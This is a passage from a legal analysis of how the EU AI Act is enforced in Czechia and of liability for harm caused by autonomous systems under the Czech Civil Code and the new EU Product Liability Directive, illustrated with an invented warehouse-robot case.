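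Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Many of these requirements are close to Polčák's performance-based rules. For example, the system must be appropriately accurate and its provider must have examined the training data for bias, but the Act leaves much of the method to the provider. Under Article 43, the provider of a credit-scoring system carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body, so the system is checked by the people who know it best but also have the most to gain if it passes.

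This approach has already caused delays. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Companies could choose their own methods but still wanted to be told what would be sufficient to comply.

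The legislators who wrote the Act were much more optimistic than Polčák about inspection, and they made testing one of its main tools. Under Article 74 of the 2024 text, the supervisory authority gets full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it. It can demand the source code only if testing and auditing have proved insufficient and it needs the code to assess conformity. Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for technical tests when the documentation is not enough to show whether someone has broken the law.

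They did not accept incomplete reasons either. The EU's general rules on market surveillance, which the Act applies to orders against risky systems, require authorities to state the exact grounds for a measure. Test results can supply those grounds. If a lender's system refused loans to 40% of women and 25% of men with similar finances, an authority could publish the figures and require the lender to justify the difference, without knowing how the system reached its decisions. Polčák's argument for incomplete reasons assumes that the only alternative is a perfect logical analysis of the algorithm, but testing is often another. His problem remains for systems that keep learning, because a test in March is weak evidence of how such a system behaves in June.

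It is unclear whether Polčák now sees it this way. His 2023 talk on certification and his invited lecture *Enforcing the AI Act* (Polčák, 2025) are known only by their titles. The lecture's subtitle, "An Institutional-Normative Challenge", recalls his 2019 distinction between missing rules and incapable institutions, but does not show what he concluded.

### What applies in December 2026, and who enforces it in Czechia

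The Act's rules take effect in stages. After the postponement, the main dates in Cooley's summary are these:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes, for new systems; enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for older systems |
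| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products such as toys and medical devices |

It is uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's default starting date is 2 August 2026, and the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions defining those systems are postponed. For now, an applicant who is refused a loan would do better to rely on the GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

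The Act binds companies in every member state directly, but each state needs its own law on institutions and penalties, as *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by ČTÚ, the Czech telecommunications regulator, explains. Member states had to designate their supervisors by 2 August 2025, and Czechia missed the deadline. The government approved a bill on 9 November 2026, but it still had to go to the Chamber of Deputies, Brejlová reported that day in *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák*. The Legislative Council, where Polčák apparently still sits, had discussed the bill in August, but his opinion of it is unknown.

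Under the bill, ČTÚ would be the main supervisor. The Czech National Bank would supervise banks and insurers, so a complaint about a bank's loan algorithm would probably go there. The data protection office would also have a supervisory role, but it disputes that role and says it will not get enough money, according to Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026). The same article wrongly gives August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. It puts the cost of the law at more than 207 million crowns for 2026 to 2028. Only the AI Office in Brussels will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for sectors such as finance.

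Czechia does not yet have a large staff of experts for this work. Sedlák reports in *ČTÚ rozjíždí dohled nad umělou inteligencí, nové oddělení zahájilo provoz* that ČTÚ opened an AI department on 1 September 2026 with three specialists and a head, Anna Hroudová, who came from an industry association. The department will get its supervisory powers only when the bill passes. According to the bill's explanatory report, ČTÚ needs at least 24 posts, so it may well have to call on the kind of outside experts that Polčák had in mind.

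According to the industry ministry, MPO (2026), the bill would also let authorities ask a company to remedy a breach before they start penalty proceedings, and drop the matter if the company complies. This could help when an authority's tests show that a system treats people unlawfully but not why, because the company would have a reason to find the fault itself.

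## Liability for harm caused by autonomous systems

When supervision fails to prevent an autonomous system from injuring someone, liability law decides who pays the injured person, usually based on who was at fault. If the system learned its behaviour, possibly nobody was. Tomíšek (2018), in *Jaký je ideální model odpovědnosti za autonomní systém?* ("What is the ideal model of liability for an autonomous system?"), imagines a self-driving car that learns in a country where pedestrians always obey traffic lights, so it drives as if no one will cross on red. In another country, where people treat a red light as advice to look around more carefully, it hits someone. It may be impossible to tell whether the manufacturer trained the car badly or the car learned this from ordinary people in a place where its owner was entitled to drive.

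Under fault-based liability, people pay only for harm they cause intentionally or carelessly. Under strict liability, a person specified by law, such as the operator of a dangerous plant, must pay even if they did nothing wrong, though a few defences are usually available. Strict liability suits learning systems because the injured person does not have to reconstruct what went wrong inside the machine. But Czech courts cannot extend it by analogy, since § 2895 of the Civil Code allows it only where a statute provides for it.

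These are the Code's most relevant rules:

| Basis of liability | Who pays | How they can avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a statutory duty (§§ 2910–2911) | Whoever breached it | Prove they were not negligent |
| Harm from a business operation (§ 2924) | The operator | Prove they took all reasonable care |
| Harm from an especially hazardous operation (§ 2925) | The operator | Prove force majeure, the victim's own conduct or an unavoidable act of a third party |
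| Harm that a thing causes by itself (§ 2937) | Whoever should have supervised it, otherwise the owner | Prove they supervised it properly |
| Harm from a defective product (§§ 2939–2942) | Mainly the manufacturer and importer | Prove, for example, that the defect arose after sale or that nobody could have discovered it at the time |

### An invented case: the warehouse robot

As an illustration, suppose that a logistics company uses wheeled robots to carry crates, and that they learn from experience how late they can brake. The staff always step aside when a robot beeps, so over several months one robot learns to brake later and later. A visiting accountant does not know that she should step aside, and the robot breaks her leg. (If a court treated the robot as a vehicle, a separate strict rule, § 2927, could apply. The example assumes that it does not.)

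A claim based on fault would be difficult. A court presumes negligence once the accountant proves that someone harmed her by breaching a statutory duty, but she must first identify a breach. Letting her walk among the robots without a safety briefing might count as a breach. Showing what the manufacturer did wrong would be much harder.

Under § 2924 the company has to prove that it took all reasonable care. Tomíšek thinks an operator could do this by choosing a suitable system, training it on relevant data and taking sensible precautions. If the company had briefed the accountant properly, it might therefore owe her nothing.

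Care is no defence under § 2925, but the accountant would have to persuade the court that the operation was especially hazardous, meaning that nobody could reasonably rule out serious harm even with due care. Heavy robots that change their own braking seem to qualify. Tomíšek doubts that a robot vacuum cleaner would. He suggests comparing the system with a human doing the same job and applying the strict rule if the human would probably have avoided the harm. A human driver would presumably have braked for the accountant. However, his test is based on a single accident rather than on how dangerous the operation is, as § 2925 requires. Robots with a better safety record than human drivers would count as hazardous whenever one of them made a mistake no human would make.

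The rule on things that cause harm by themselves works poorly here. As with the robot lawnmower, nobody is meant to watch the machine, so it is unclear what would count as proper supervision. The parties could also dispute whether the robot caused the harm "by itself" if it learned to brake late from the staff.

If the accountant sued the manufacturer, she would argue that the robot was less safe than people could reasonably expect. The manufacturer would reply that the robot was safe when sold and learned the dangerous behaviour in the warehouse. Her best answer is that a robot able to unlearn safe braking was defective from the start. Tomíšek accepts that a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the system learned the behaviour after sale, but this is hard to do when nobody can trace the cause.

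Suppose the accountant loses her savings because a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable investment. Tomíšek holds that software does not automatically count as a thing under the Code, which rules out § 2937, and that the product rules cover only movable things. The accountant would therefore have to rely on the rules for operators. He thinks a customer service system could even count as especially hazardous, since nobody can exclude mistakes. This stretches the rule a long way, because the definition he quotes, from a 1995 judgment of the High Court in Prague, describes equipment that uses a natural force and is highly likely to cause serious damage nearby.

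Operators cannot count on avoiding liability by blaming automation, at least in Germany. epravo.cz's *Umělá inteligence před německými soudy* ("Artificial intelligence before the German courts") describes an automated database that mixed up two companies and wrongly reported that one of them faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court held the operator liable even though its terms warned that it collected the data fully automatically and that they could be wrong.

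### Polčák on special legislation and data trusts

Polčák's main contribution to this debate is a 2018 article in *Bulletin advokacie*, the Czech Bar Association's journal, titled *Odpovědnost umělé inteligence a informační útvary bez právní subjektivity* ("Liability of AI and information entities without legal personality"). In it, he discusses whether autonomous systems need their own liability legislation, and the possible use of data trusts. The abstract does not state his conclusion on either.

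Tomíšek reports some of Polčák's reasoning, citing a conference paper that Polčák published that year under almost the same title. In it, Polčák used the Tay example and expected makers to cover liability mostly through insurance. Tomíšek also cites him when arguing that uncertainty about who is liable can make a system more expensive or even uninsurable, and that the law should not make claims so easy that it encourages unfounded lawsuits.

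These points do not show whether Polčák wanted a new statute. If insurers are going to pay most claims, the main thing is that everyone knows who has to buy the policy. A statute could settle that faster than courts could by interpreting the existing rules. Another Czech team preferred to start with interpretation. In *Analýza právně-etických aspektů rozvoje umělé inteligence a jejích aplikací v ČR*, a 2018 study for the Government Office, Krausová, Matejka and colleagues found the existing rules on harm usable for the time being, given how people were using AI. They wanted legal scholars to clarify what "due supervision" means and when a manufacturer can escape liability, and warned that the rules might not be enough once systems became more complex and interconnected.

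Krausová and colleagues recommended that the government consider data trusts, in which someone holds and manages data for the benefit of others. These trusts would contain data free of legal restrictions, which developers could use to train their systems. Such a trust could reduce harm, because a system's behaviour depends on its data, and there would be someone to ask about the data after an accident.

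Polčák's title also brings to mind the Czech trust fund (*svěřenský fond*), a pool of property that has a trustee but no owner and is not a legal person. Zibner (2018), then a doctoral student at Polčák's institute, considered it as an alternative model for AI in an article on legal personality. Such a fund could hold money for a robot's victims. But Polčák's English title refers to "information trusts" and his keywords to "data trusts", so he was probably thinking of data at least as much as money.

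### Tomíšek's model and electronic persons

Tomíšek gives a full answer to the question of legislation. He is a practising lawyer who was also an external doctoral student at Polčák's institute, and the institute's Czech journal published his article. He is therefore a colleague working on the same subject rather than an outside critic.

He would make the operator strictly liable, along the lines of § 2925, because the operator decides what the system does. For example, a small developer may sell a general program for talking to customers, which a bank then uses to give investment advice. The developer cannot foresee the losses and would have to insure against the worst case, raising the price for everyone. The bank knows the risk and can afford to pay. Tomíšek accepts that the balance is different for a voice-controlled home assistant, where a large manufacturer can predict how consumers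 will use it.

The maker would be liable for software as well as physical products, but could avoid liability by proving that it took all reasonable precautions. An operator who had compensated a victim could recover the money from a maker who had not taken those precautions. Contributors to non-commercial open-source software would be liable only for intent or gross negligence. Operators would have to carry insurance, and a guarantee fund would cover victims of uninsured systems. Tomíšek would begin with spot checks on insurance, because registering every system could burden operators too much.

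One of Polčák's arguments for protecting careful makers is that a maker that had to pay for harm regardless of its precautions would have no reason to invest in them. This is mistaken, because precautions save the maker money by preventing accidents, even when they are no defence in court. His better argument is that liability for harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent does not make the product safer and may discourage companies from selling something useful.

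The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics went further, asking the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for the damage they caused. The accountant could then sue the robot, but because it owns nothing, somebody would have to fund or insure it, which the law could require without making it a person. Legal personality might even leave her worse off if the company could blame the robot and refuse to pay. Tomíšek treats legal personality for AI as a problem for the distant future. Parliament abandoned the idea in October 2020, when it declared legal personality for AI systems unnecessary. It instead proposed a system close to Tomíšek's model, with strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems.

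### Who must prevent harm online

Polčák's later articles are about harm that people cause through computers, but they also cover how much a company must do to prevent harm it did not intend. In "Protiprávní jednání a škoda online" ("Unlawful conduct and damage online"), in Česká advokátní komora's *Bulletin advokacie* (2021), he argues that virtual harm can be real. He describes a player in Shanghai who lent a friend a magic sword in an online game. The friend sold it for 7,200 yuan, and the police refused to help because they did not regard the sword as real property. Polčák thinks that under Czech law the player would not own the sword but would have a contractual claim against the game's operator, and his loss would still count. The Code recognises virtual losses but protects people much less when the cause of the harm is virtual, as the chatbot example shows.

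Polčák also considers the liability of companies whose services people use to cause harm. In 1984 the US Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for copyright infringement by owners of its video recorders, because the machines also had substantial lawful uses. Justice Blackmun dissented, objecting that this gave Sony no reason to design recorders that would prevent infringement. EU law later gave companies that host users' content similar protection from liability, which lasts until they know, or should know, about the unlawful conduct. Polčák sees courts and legislators moving back towards Blackmun's view. He argues that hosting companies now have almost perfect control over their virtual environments and can predict users' behaviour with considerable accuracy. He accepts filters against material such as child pornography, but is wary of using them in copyright disputes or politics, because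 they intrude on privacy and free expression.

Polčák finds a "control test" in the EU case law on platforms. The Court of Justice treated Uber as a transport company because it had decisive influence over the drivers' conditions and could exclude them. It treated Airbnb as an intermediary because it had much less control over the rentals.

Polčák does not apply the test to autonomous systems. It would fit them only partly, because a company that can switch a system off may still not control what the system learns. But a manufacturer that regularly updates its robots' software has far more control over them after the sale than Sony had over a video recorder.

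Cyberattacks raise a similar question, since attackers often work through other people's badly protected machines. Polčák (2022), in *Soukromoprávní odpovědnost za kyberútok* ("Private-law liability for cyberattacks"), discusses ransomware, which locks a victim's data until they pay, and DDoS attacks, which overwhelm a service with traffic. It is unclear from the abstract whether he would hold the owner of a hijacked machine liable. Tomíšek would release the operator of an autonomous system from liability under § 2925 if the system was reasonably secured and a criminal had taken it over.

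### The new Product Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to base claims on fault. According to *AI a odpovědnost* (2024), a Czech presentation on AI and liability, claimants would have had to show that someone had breached a duty of care meant to prevent that kind of damage, that the breach had probably affected the system's output, and that the output had led to the damage. The defendant would then have had to disprove the link between the breach and the output. *Umělá inteligence*, in the 2024 textbook, presents this proposal and the AI Act as the EU's two specific instruments on AI. Two months after the book came out, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later in 2025.

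The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, with an exception for open-source software outside commercial activity, as Tomíšek wanted. It does not give makers the general defence of having taken reasonable precautions, which he also wanted.

The accountant's claim against the manufacturer would be stronger under the new rules. Courts must consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it is defective. The manufacturer can no longer avoid liability by showing that a defect arose later if software under its control caused the defect. If the accountant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to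 show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and the manufacturer must then disprove it. She therefore does not need to explain how the robot's learned settings produced the late braking.

The directive does not cover the loss of the accountant's savings, because it applies to death, injury, and damage to property and data, but not to purely financial loss. Its recitals also exclude discrimination, so it does not help a woman if a lender's system unlawfully refuses her a loan. The withdrawn directive could have helped both women, who now have to rely mainly on national liability rules and, where someone has misused their personal data, on the GDPR. National law also still governs the operator's liability, so §§ 2924 and 2925 will remain important.

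Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until Czechia does so, an injured person cannot enforce it directly against a private manufacturer. Czech courts would have to interpret the Civil Code in line with the directive as far as possible, but it is doubtful that they could extend a rule about movable things to all software. Products already on the market generally stay under the old rules. The recitals make an exception for substantial modifications, including those caused by a system's continuous learning, so a robot sold in 2025 could come under the new rules if its learning substantially modifies it.
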